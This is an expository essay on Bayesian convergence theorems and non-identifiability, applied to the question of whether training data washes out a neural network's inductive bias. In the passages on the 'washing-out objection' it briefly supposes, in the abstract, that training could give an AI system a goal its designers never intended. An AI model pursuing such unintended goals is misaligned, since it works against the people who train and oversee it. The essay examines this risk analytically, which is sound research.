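# When data outweighs the prior, and when it cannot: Bayesian convergence and non-identifiability in machine learning

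## What does it mean for data to wash out a prior?

Bayesian inference revises the probabilities of hypotheses as data come in. It has to start from a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned without using the data, and two people can start from very different priors. This can seem like a serious defect in a method meant to deliver objective conclusions, and the standard reply is that the prior stops mattering once there are enough data. The data are then said to wash out the prior. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment "will swamp divergent prior distributions with the clarity and sharpness of its results".

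The same idea has since appeared in machine learning. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. The training process itself favors some functions over others. Some people infer from the Bayesian result that, with enough training data, this bias stops affecting what the network learns, including any goals it acquires.

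### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a hypothesis has before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability the hypothesis gives to the data that then turn up. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after Bayes' rule has taken the data into account. The rule is easiest to see at work on two competing hypotheses, A and B, whose odds are just the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

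posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states explicitly that the data affect the odds only through the likelihood ratio. If the observations are independent given each hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per observation, while the prior odds enter only once.

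Suppose A is the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and B the hypothesis that it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Seven heads and three tails multiply the odds by about 2.3, which is mild evidence. At the same rate, 700 heads and 300 tails multiply them by about 5 × 10³⁵. Someone who started out at a million to one against A would reach even odds after roughly 170 flips, and after 1,000 flips that prior would barely affect their conclusion. Enough flips at this rate would overcome any prior against A except a probability of exactly zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

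Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, a form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends for thinking about the strength of evidence. The log of the prior odds is then one term, added to a log-likelihood ratio for each observation. Most of the intuition behind washing out is that the sum of these ratios grows with the data while the prior term stays fixed.

### Two people and a coin

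Usually there are more than two candidates. A coin's chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, so a prior has to spread probability over the whole range. A convenient family of priors for this is the Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior has an average of a/(a + b), and after s heads and f tails it becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior, whose average is

(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose Ana has no opinion about the coin and starts from Beta(1,1), which is flat. Ben has handled coins from the same maker and expects about 80% heads, so he starts from Beta(20,5). They watch the same flips, and their estimates of the chance of heads (the posterior means) change as follows.

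| | Ana, Beta(1,1) | Ben, Beta(20,5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flips | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| After 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.105 |
| After 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.003 |

The note *Posterior mean* (2026) describes the estimate as a weighted average of the prior's mean and the observed frequency, with weights a + b and the number of flips. So a + b is the prior's effective sample size, and Ben's prior counts for as much as 25 flips and Ana's for 2. After ten flips, Ben's prior still has 25/35 of the weight, or 71%, but after a thousand it has only 2.4%. Data washes out a prior by shrinking its influence on the posterior in this way.

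Ana's posterior also gets narrower. Its standard deviation falls from 0.13 after ten flips to 0.014 after a thousand, and Ben's ends up about as narrow. Statisticians call this posterior concentration, which means that posterior probability gathers in ever smaller regions around one hypothesis, here that the chance of heads is about 0.7.

How much data is enough depends on the prior. A third person, Cleo, also expects 80% heads but holds that view far more firmly, with a Beta(2000,500) prior. After the same thousand flips, her estimate is 0.771, the same as Ben's after ten. Enough flips will overwhelm any given Beta prior, but no fixed number of flips, however large, will overwhelm every Beta prior.

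Real datasets are often large enough to weaken a prior's influence but too small to remove it. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, from *Bayes Rules!*, uses the example of estimating the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. An optimist with a Beta(14,1) prior who sees 6 of 13 films pass still estimates 71%. If 46 of 99 films pass, the optimist's estimate falls to 53%, while a pessimist with a Beta(5,11) prior would estimate 44%. Those 99 films would narrow the gap between their estimates from 62 percentage points to about 8.

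### Identifiable and observationally equivalent

The coin is a friendly case, because each possible bias gives its own distinct set of probabilities to the flips. Plenty of hypotheses lack this property. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every possible set of data of the kind someone is collecting. For example:

A: the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the mint struck it on a Monday.  
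B: the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the mint struck it on a Tuesday.

A parameter value or hypothesis is identifiable if no other is observationally equivalent to it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) states the same condition in terms of the mapping from parameter values to probability distributions over data. The model is identified when no two values map to the same distribution. The coin's bias is identifiable from flips, since any two values of it give different chances of a head. The day the coin was minted is not identifiable from flips, since it doesn't affect the chance of a head once the bias is fixed.

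Both definitions are relative to a kind of data. The mint's ledger would distinguish the Monday coin from the Tuesday coin, though no number of flips could, so the two hypotheses do differ about something observable. This matters in machine learning because the examples a system trains on are one kind of data and its behaviour in later use is another.

### The vocabulary in machine learning

In machine learning, the training data correspond to the Bayesian evidence, and how well a function fits them corresponds to the likelihood. Inductive bias corresponds to the prior. It is whatever, apart from the training data, makes a learning process choose one solution over another. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes it in *Inductive biases stick around* as an implicit prior that comes from the network's architecture and from training by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly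 adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

Ordinary neural network training only loosely resembles Bayesian inference, because it produces one setting of the weights rather than a probability for every hypothesis. So the Bayesian theorems do not automatically apply to networks, and anyone who wants to use them there has to argue that the two processes are alike in the relevant respects.

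A hypothesis can also be defined as a point in either weight space, the set of possible weight settings, or function space, the set of input-output functions those settings produce. Even in a tiny model, different weight settings can produce the same function. If the output is w₁ × w₂ × x, then the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute 6x. Plummer (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models*, lists neural networks among the models in which distinct parameter values can yield the same distribution over data. Such differences between weight settings don't matter if we care only about outputs.

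An overparameterized model, which has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data, can fit that data with functions that differ on other inputs. Suppose the training distribution, from which the training inputs are drawn, produces only 0, 1 and 2, and the correct outputs are 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A cubic polynomial is overparameterized here because it has four adjustable coefficients, one more than three points require. The line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit the data perfectly, but at x = 3, which is outside the training distribution, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9.

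### The learner's prior and the observer's prior

The word "prior" has two uses in this area, and people often switch between them when arguing about AI. The learner's prior is the inductive bias, the training process's tendency to favour some functions over others. It is a property of the architecture and the training procedure, whether or not anyone knows it. The observer's prior is a person's credence about what training will produce. This is the ordinary philosophical sense of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains as the credences someone has before acquiring the new evidence.

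The polynomial example shows how much these can differ. A program that always returns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits its data will return y = x on the three points above. An observer who does not know how the program works might give even odds to the line and the curve, but after running it once she is certain that it returns the line. That single observation has washed out her prior, but not the program's, because its preference for low degree alone decided between two functions that fit the data equally well.

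Conversely, feeding the program a million more examples at 0, 1 and 2 would greatly increase the quantity of the learner's evidence, but the observer would be as unsure as before if she never looked at the result. She updates on evidence about the outcomes of training, which can come from test results, earlier training runs or the source code. So "priors wash out" could be a claim about researchers, who may come to agree as they study more trained systems, or about the training process. Only the second claim bears on whether inductive bias shapes what a network learns.

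### The washing-out objection

According to various arguments about AI risk, the inductive bias of training may give a system a goal its designers never intended. The washing-out objection is that enough training data makes inductive bias irrelevant to what a system learns, including its goals. Hubinger says he has sometimes heard a version of this objection, which he thinks is quite wrong.

Suppose gradient descent is heavily biased in a direction nobody knows, and that it even favours some rival over the intended function by odds of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Suppose also that the average training example favours the intended function by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. In base-ten logarithms, the intended function starts 1,000 behind and gains about 0.0043 per example. It draws level after roughly 231,000 examples, which is a small training set by current standards. After another 231,000, it is ahead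 by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. Doubling the initial gap in log odds would only double the number of examples needed.

In this form, the objection requires that the intended function start with more than zero probability and that the small edge persist. It doesn't require an unbiased training process, any knowledge of what the bias is, or examples that are individually very informative. Applied to goals, the reasoning is that a system pursuing the wrong goal would sooner or later act differently from one pursuing the right goal, and training would penalize the difference. With enough such occasions, the wrong goal would lose, however strongly the learning process favoured it at the outset. The argument also has established mathematics behind it, in the convergence theorems associated with Doob, with Bernstein and von Mises, and with Blackwell and Dubins.

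This argument depends almost entirely on the ratio being 1.01. If the rival fits every training example exactly as well as the intended function does, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and no number of examples can offset the prior at all. The line and the curve fit equally well in this way on the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Does the objection still hold when many functions, or many goals, fit the data equally well?

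## What do the convergence theorems prove, and under what conditions?

The convergence theorems don't help the objection when rival hypotheses fit all possible data equally well. Every theorem which concludes that the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis assumes identifiability, and its proof uses that assumption at a particular step. The three most important theorems here are Joseph Doob's from 1949, Lorraine Schwartz's from 1965, and the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, which has roots in Laplace's work from 1774.

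In these theorems, θ is a parameter value or hypothesis, P_θ is the distribution it gives to a single observation, θ₀ is the true value and n is the number of observations. Unless stated otherwise, the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. A posterior is consistent at θ₀ if it concentrates around θ₀, meaning that, with probability one, the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of θ₀, however small, goes to 1 as n grows.

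### Doob's theorem

Doob gave only the outline of a proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies the rest. His version, slightly simplified, is this. Suppose that

- for every event A, the probability P_θ(A) is a measurable function of θ, and
- θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

Then, for any prior Π, the posterior is consistent at every parameter value in some set of prior probability 1.

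If different hypotheses always predict different data, then enough data will lead a Bayesian to the true one, unless the truth belongs to a set of hypotheses that together have prior probability zero. Practically every model in use meets the technical condition of measurability. The other condition is identifiability, and *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) still states it in almost the same form. The theorem does not restrict the number of parameters, the smoothness of the model or the shape of the prior.

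The proof first shows that the posterior converges, then that its limit is the truth. The first step uses martingales, which are sequences in which the expected next value always equals the present one. A Bayesian's estimates form a martingale if she computes the expectation with her own prior. For example, Ana's estimate before any flips is 0.5. She gives probability 0.5 to heads, which would raise her estimate to 2/3, and 0.5 to tails, which would lower it to 1/3, so her expected next estimate is also 0.5. If she expected her estimate to rise, she should already have raised it. Martingales of this kind converge, so the posterior probability of any claim about θ converges too. Its limit is the probability she would give the claim after seeing the whole infinite sequence of data.

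It remains to show that the infinite sequence determines θ. By the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of an event matches its probability under P_θ, so the sequence determines the distribution P_θ. If only one parameter value has that distribution, the sequence also determines θ. Miller makes this precise by defining, for each θ, the set of all sequences whose long-run frequencies match P_θ. If θ and θ′ have different distributions, some event has different probabilities under the two, so no sequence can belong to both sets. This step fails when θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent, because their sets are the same. The posterior still converges, but it need not converge to the true value. For the Monday coin and the Tuesday coin, it stays equal to the prior no matter how much data arrives.

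In that case, the Bayesian still learns the distribution of the data. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states Doob's theorem for a prior over distributions rather than parameters. This version has no separate identifiability condition, because two different distributions are never observationally equivalent. Two people can therefore come to agree on the distribution of the data while still disagreeing about which hypothesis explains it.

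Doob's theorem allows exceptions on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. Someone who holds the prior is therefore certain that their posterior will converge to the truth, but people who don't share that prior have more reason to worry. For example, if a prior puts all its probability on a coin being fair, the theorem holds, but the posterior is consistent only at 0.5, and every other bias is an exception. Miller thinks this counts against poorly chosen priors more than against the theorem. With finitely many parameters, anyone can choose a prior density that is positive everywhere, and the exceptions then have total volume zero. He grants that the theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular θ is an exception, and that with infinitely many parameters the exceptions can be a very large set even if the prior looks sensible.

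*Asymptotics of Posteriors and Model Selection* (2001), a set of lecture notes, proves Doob's theorem, which guarantees that the posterior for an identifiable model is consistent except on a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. A hypothesis with positive prior probability cannot belong to such a set, so the posterior is consistent there. Therefore, if a prior gives positive probability to every hypothesis in a finite or countable list, identifiability is enough for consistency, even when the initial odds against the true hypothesis are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. This supports the washing-out objection, provided that the inductive bias doesn't exclude the intended function altogether.

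Convergence can also fail when observations are not repeated under the same conditions. Suppose a scientist observes θ·x plus noise of variance 1, setting x to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Different values of θ give each observation a different distribution, so the model is identifiable, but the later observations carry almost no information. If her prior for θ is normal with variance 1, even infinitely many observations only reduce the variance to 0.75. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) links Doob's theorem for observations with differing distributions to orthogonality, which roughly means that no infinite sequence of data is compatible with two values of θ. The likelihood ratio in the washing-out objection may therefore never overcome the prior if it decays from 1.01 toward 1.

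### Schwartz's theorem

Schwartz's theorem gives conditions under which the posterior is consistent at a fixed true distribution P₀, which removes Doob's exception. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes the theorem as the basis for many modern results about models with infinitely many parameters.

One of its conditions uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution P fits data that come from P₀:

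K(P₀, P) = average of log [p₀(x) / p(x)] over observations x from P₀

Here p₀(x) and p(x) are the probabilities, or probability densities, of x under the two distributions. The divergence is the log-likelihood ratio that an average observation contributes in favour of the truth. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P rules out something that can happen under P₀. (It isn't a distance in the usual sense, since swapping P₀ and P generally changes its value.)

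If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, the divergence is 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.0823 in natural logarithms. Over a thousand flips, this adds up to about 82.3, which is the natural logarithm of the factor of roughly 5 × 10³⁵ that 700 heads and 300 tails produced earlier.

In Kleijn's statement of the theorem, U is any neighbourhood of P₀, and a test is any rule that takes n observations and either accepts or rejects P₀. Suppose that

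- *prior mass:* for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions P with K(P₀, P) < δ, and
- *tests:* there is a sequence of tests for which the chance of rejecting P₀ when it is true goes to 0, and the chance of accepting P₀ when the truth lies outside U also goes to 0, uniformly over everything outside U.

Then the posterior probability of U goes to 1, with probability one under P₀.

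The argument compares hypotheses near the truth with those outside U. If good tests exist, the combined likelihood of the hypotheses outside U, relative to the truth, falls roughly like e^(−cn) for some c > 0. The prior-mass condition gives a positive total prior probability m to hypotheses whose expected log-likelihood per observation is within c/2 of the truth's. Their combined prior-weighted likelihood, relative to the truth, is at least about m × e^(−cn/2). The posterior odds on the hypotheses outside U are therefore at most about (1/m) × e^(−cn/2), which goes to zero however small m is. To overcome an unfavourable prior, the number of observations has to exceed roughly (2/c) × log(1/m). Because this number grows only with the logarithm of 1/m, the data can overcome huge initial odds when c is not too small.

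The tests that Schwartz's theorem requires cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent parameters. If θ and θ′ are equivalent, any test rejects θ with the same probability whichever of them is true. The chance of wrongly rejecting θ and the chance of wrongly accepting it when θ′ is true therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both go to 0. Applications of the theorem to complicated models have to deal with this explicitly. For example, *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) uses Schwartz's theorem to recover the correct probability density for the data, but needs identifiability to recover the model's parameters from that density.

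Kleijn also proves that, for two sets of hypotheses that each have positive prior probability, the posterior ends up on the correct set if and only if some sequence of tests separates the two. Both the convergence and the separation allow exceptions with prior probability zero. So the data override the prior on exactly those questions that some test could settle with data of the same kind. This seems to me the most useful fact for judging the washing-out objection, since it replaces a vague appeal to "enough data" with a condition one can check.

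Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2013) gives an example in which all observations fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. A hypothesis that puts the interval in a slightly wrong place rules out values that will eventually occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite, and no prior can meet the prior-mass condition. The posterior is still consistent, because a single observation outside the supposed interval eliminates the hypothesis.

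### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem

Doob's and Schwartz's theorems establish where the posterior concentrates. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem also describes the posterior's limiting shape, and the proof shows how the prior's influence vanishes.

It relies on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the truth. For a single parameter,

I(θ₀) = −(average second derivative of log p_θ(x) at θ = θ₀), over observations x from P_θ₀

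With several parameters, I(θ₀) is a matrix of such second derivatives. When Fisher information is high, the log-likelihood falls steeply away from θ₀, so fewer observations are needed to distinguish θ₀ from nearby values. For a coin, I(θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)], which is about 4.8 at θ = 0.7.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂, is the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability. For a coin it is the observed frequency of heads. Under the conditions below, the posterior for large n is approximately

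a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹/n

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, gives an equivalent formal version, in which the total variation distance between the posterior and a normal distribution goes to zero. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set. The prior doesn't appear in the limit, so two people whose priors both meet the conditions will agree about the most likely value and how uncertain to be.

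After a thousand flips of the coin, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.21/1000), or 0.0145, and Ana's actual figure is 0.014. After ten flips, the formula gives 0.145 and her figure is 0.13.

The prior loses its influence because the likelihood narrows as n grows. Near the true parameter value, the log-likelihood is close to a parabola whose curvature grows in proportion to n, so the likelihood is close to a normal curve with a width of order 1/√n. Once this curve is narrow enough, a continuous prior density hardly varies across it. The density then acts as a constant factor, which cancels when Bayes' rule normalizes the posterior.

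Each of the theorem's main conditions protects part of this argument:

- *A fixed, finite number of parameters.* The parabola is a good approximation only when there are many observations per parameter.
- *Identifiability.* The likelihood must have one dominant peak. If two parameter values are observationally equivalent, it has two equally high peaks, and the prior continues to set their relative weights.
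- *Non-singular Fisher information.* The log-likelihood must curve in every direction. If it is flat to second order in some direction, the matrix has no inverse and the formula for the covariance is meaningless.
- *A prior density that is continuous and positive at the truth.* Otherwise the prior wouldn't be approximately constant near the truth, or would exclude it.

The theorem also needs a smooth likelihood and a truth that doesn't lie on the edge of the parameter space.

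Non-singular Fisher information is a separate requirement from identifiability. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 + t³, and the true t is 0. Different values of t give different chances of heads, so t is identifiable. But the chance of heads barely changes as t moves away from 0, and the Fisher information at t = 0 is zero. After a million flips, the uncertainty about the chance of heads is about 0.0005, while the uncertainty about t is about 0.08, the cube root of 0.0005. The posterior still concentrates on the truth, but much more slowly, and it doesn't approach a normal distribution.

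Relaxing the requirement of a fixed dimension takes a lot of data. Lee, Choi and Chae (2025), in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, analyze a Bayesian who receives data in batches and replaces the posterior with a normal approximation after each batch. If the number of parameters p grows with the data, their result holds when the batch size is well above p³. For a thousand parameters, that means well over a billion observations per batch. This is a sufficient condition for a particular procedure, so smaller batches may be enough. But they conjecture that the result fails if the data arrive one observation at a time, because the quadratic approximation is good only when a batch contains far more observations than there are parameters.

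Even with one parameter, the theorem's approximation can require a very large n to be accurate. Cleo's Beta(2000,500) prior is continuous and positive at 0.7, so the theorem applies to her. But after a thousand flips with 70% heads, her estimate of 0.771 is almost five of the theorem's standard deviations from 0.7. After a million flips at the same frequency, it is still half a standard deviation away. The error from her prior shrinks like 1/n and the standard deviation like 1/√n, so the error eventually becomes negligible relative to the standard deviation.

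### Failures in identifiable models

With infinitely many parameters, a posterior can converge to the wrong answer even though every hypothesis is identifiable. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) compares a coin with a die that has one face for each positive integer. The coin's posterior is consistent at the true bias exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every interval around that bias, but the corresponding condition is not enough for the infinite die.

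*Asymptotics of Posteriors and Model Selection* illustrates the mechanism with a list of rival distributions. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Rival number m is almost the same, but it gives values below 1/m a tiny density of e^(−m). On average, one observation in m falls below 1/m, and each of these lowers the rival's log-likelihood by m units relative to the truth. The average reduction is therefore about 1 per observation for every large m. As m increases, the rivals get closer to the truth in the ordinary sense, but their Kullback-Leibler divergence from it rises toward 1. If the prior probabilities of the rivals fall fast enough as m increases, the posterior never concentrates near the truth, even though every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

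David Freedman made this kind of failure famous in 1963. In his example, the truth is a geometric distribution on the positive integers, the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, and the posterior converges to a different geometric distribution. Some statisticians objected that he had needed to know the truth to construct the prior. In 1965 he removed that dependence. Half the prior probability goes to one distribution Q that allows every integer, and the other half is spread over distributions that each exclude some integer. Distributions with an excluded integer can be arbitrarily close to any distribution, so this prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible truth. But if the truth allows every integer, each of these distributions will lose all its posterior probability once an integer it excludes appears in the data. Kleijn explains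 that, for a suitable spread, all the posterior probability ends up on Q, whether or not Q is near the truth.

Freedman went on to prove that such failures are typical in a topological sense. Among all pairs of a truth and a prior, the consistent pairs form a meagre set, the topological counterpart of a set with probability zero. This is compatible with Doob's theorem because the truths for which a given prior fails have probability zero under that prior, even though they can make up most of the space in the topological sense.

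Kleijn argues that Freedman's result only shows that a condition was missing, and that Schwartz had already found it. A distribution that gives zero probability to an integer that can occur has infinite Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, so Freedman's priors can put mass arbitrarily close to the truth in the ordinary sense and still fail Schwartz's prior-mass condition. Freedman also identified a family of priors that are consistent for every distribution on the integers, and any prior has a close approximation in that family. Suitable priors are therefore available, but a Bayesian has to choose them with consistency in mind.

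Diaconis and Freedman showed that a Bayesian estimate can fail to converge under a prior that a practising statistician had proposed, not just under a contrived one. The problem is to estimate a quantity θ from measurements with random errors. The distribution of the errors is unknown but symmetric around zero, which makes θ identifiable. The prior for θ is normal, and the prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never settles on θ. With a large sample, it is near θ + γ about half the time and near θ − γ the other half, for some fixed γ above zero. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to θ.

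The estimate goes wrong because the calculation ends up treating the errors as Cauchy-distributed. Suppose every error is either +2 or −2. The Cauchy curve that best fits such data is centred about 1.73 above or below θ, and more measurements only favour those two wrong values more strongly. Diaconis and Freedman then smooth the two-valued errors into the three-peaked distribution.

They conclude that "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have", which contradicts the usual slogan that data swamp the prior. They restrict this conclusion to problems with many parameters, and accept that in smooth problems with few parameters the data will swamp the details of the prior. They also expect the same problem to appear in large finite samples, but offer this as an opinion and leave the finite-sample case to later work.

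### When no hypothesis in the model is true

Statisticians call a model misspecified if it doesn't contain the true distribution. The posterior then cannot converge to the truth, but it often converges to the model's best approximation. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that, under conditions on the prior and the size of the model, the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the prior's support that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

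There can be several such points. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, shows that the set to which the posterior is eventually confined, called the asymptotic carrier, may contain more than one point. Berk also gives an example in which the posterior never settles down within that set. Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses considered are a 70% chance of heads and a 30% chance. Both are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on the 70% hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A difference of 100 is typical after 10,000 flips, and it produces odds of more than 10³⁶ to one in favour of whichever hypothesis is ahead. But the lead will keep changing forever. The hypotheses are not observationally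 equivalent, since every flip changes the odds between them, but the data have no lasting tendency to favour either.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior of a misspecified model still approaches a normal shape if the model is smooth and contains a single best approximation to the true distribution. They deduce that the posterior's stated uncertainty is then unreliable. In the limit, the posterior covariance is V⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at the best approximation. But the posterior's centre varies from one dataset to another with covariance V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, where J is the covariance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. The two covariances are equal when the model is correct, because J then equals V. Under misspecification, the posterior variance can be larger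 than, equal to or smaller than the variance of the centre (*Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, 2023).

For example, suppose a statistician estimates a mean assuming that the observations have variance 1, when the true variance is 4. Her 95% intervals will contain the true mean only about 67% of the time, however much data she collects. *Variational bagging* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason to modify the ordinary posterior.

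A misspecified posterior is guaranteed to find the best available hypothesis only under further conditions. Bochkina describes simulations by other researchers in which the posterior approached the best mixture of several hypotheses instead of concentrating on the best single one. This can happen when the model doesn't contain such mixtures.

The table lists the main results. Its last column covers a model that has observationally equivalent parameter values but meets the other conditions as far as possible.

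| Theorem | What converges | Main conditions | What is left without identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doob | The posterior, to the true θ, except on a set with prior probability zero | Independent observations from one distribution; identifiability | The posterior still converges and finds the true distribution of the data, but not which equivalent θ is correct |
| Schwartz | The posterior, to a particular truth | Positive prior probability in every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth; tests that separate it from its rivals | Concentration on the true distribution, if tests can separate distributions, but not on one parameter value |
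| Bernstein-von Mises | The shape of the posterior, to a normal distribution around θ̂ with covariance I(θ₀)⁻¹/n | Fixed finite dimension; identifiability; non-singular Fisher information; continuous, positive prior density at the truth | No single normal limit for θ; the prior still sets the weights of equivalent values |
| Berk; Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) | The posterior, to the set of best approximations | Enough prior probability near the best approximations; limits on the size of the model | Concentration on the whole set of equivalent best approximations, with the prior dividing the probability among them |
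| Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) | The shape of the posterior, to a normal distribution near the best approximation | A smooth model with a single best approximation; tests; enough prior probability nearby | No single normal limit for θ |

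## Can people agree on predictions and still disagree on the explanation?

People can agree on predictions and still disagree on the explanation, even after infinitely many shared observations. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians who watch the same stream of data come to make the same forecasts about the rest of it. Their theorem doesn't assume identifiability, because it concerns only future observations from that stream. Two people may therefore make the same forecasts forever and still disagree about why the data look as they do, or about what to expect from a different stream.

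### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an infinite stream of observations x₁, x₂, x₃, .... Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. When this holds in both directions, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the two people as agreeing on which events are possible. These events include facts about the whole stream, such as a coin's long-run frequency of heads being exactly 0.5.

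After n observations, the disagreement between the two is

d_n = the largest value of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| over all events A in the rest of the stream

Here d_n is the total variation distance between the forecasts of P and Q after n observations. The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n goes to 0 with probability one under Q.

The condition can hold between people with extremely different priors. Suppose P is a mixture that gives Q a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Anything impossible under P is then impossible under Q, so the theorem applies. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) points out that if Q is instead the process that generates the data, the theorem implies that P's forecasts eventually become accurate.

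But absolute continuity fails when one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 70% of the time and another is certain that it does so exactly 50% of the time. Both give positive probability to every finite sequence of flips, yet each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other is certain of, and neither will ever change their mind. Pomatto and colleagues also show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for forecasts to merge.

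The proof follows the likelihood ratio between the two people:

Z_n = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)

Let P be Ana, who has a flat prior over the coin's bias, and Q be Ben, who expects about 80% heads. Before any flips, the ratio Z is 1. A head would raise it to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and a tail would lower it to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Ana thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she expects Z to average 1 after the flip. The ratio is therefore a martingale under her probabilities, and it converges. It is about 1.93 after 7 heads in 10 flips and about 1.97 after 700 heads in 1,000. If the frequency of heads stays at 0.7, the ratio settles at 1.96, which is Ben's prior density at 0.7 divided by Ana's.

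Once the ratio has settled, further data hardly favour either person over the other, which can happen only if they are making nearly the same forecasts. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, makes this exact. If Z is the limit of the ratio, then

d_n = (P's expected value of |Z − Z_n|, given the first n observations) / (2 × Z_n)

The numerator goes to zero, while the denominator converges to a positive limit with probability one under Q. Absolute continuity guarantees that, with probability one under Q, Z_n doesn't grow without bound. For the two people certain of 70% and 50%, Z_n does grow without bound if Q is right.

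Forecasts about the distant future converge much more slowly than forecasts about the next observation. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior who watch the same coin. After 600 flips, their probabilities for heads on the next flip are about one percentage point apart, but d_n is still 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. This means their probabilities still differ by 0.23 for some claim about the infinite future, such as whether the long-run frequency of heads will exceed a particular value.

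The theorem's conclusion also holds only "with probability one under Q". The coin in this simulation has a fixed bias of 0.65, and both priors give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, as any continuous prior does. QuantEcon therefore notes that Blackwell-Dubins does not guarantee convergence for this stream, and that the convergence follows from the Bernstein-von Mises theorem instead.

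### Forecasts without explanations

Suppose a machine flips a coin and it lands heads 70% of the time. One hypothesis is that the coin is weighted and the machine is neutral. The other is that the coin is fair and the machine's way of throwing it favours heads. Dana gives the weighted coin a probability of 90%, while Eli gives it 10%. The two hypotheses are observationally equivalent as long as the machine does the flipping, so Dana and Eli make identical forecasts from the start. After a million flips, their forecasts will still be identical, and their probabilities for the weighted coin will still be 90% and 10%.

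The disagreement has consequences as soon as someone tosses the coin by hand. Assuming that a hand toss adds no bias of its own, Dana's probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68%, and Eli's is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 52%. Blackwell-Dubins has no bearing on this gap, because the hand tosses don't belong to the stream they have been watching. (Testing a neural network on inputs unlike its training data raises the same problem.)

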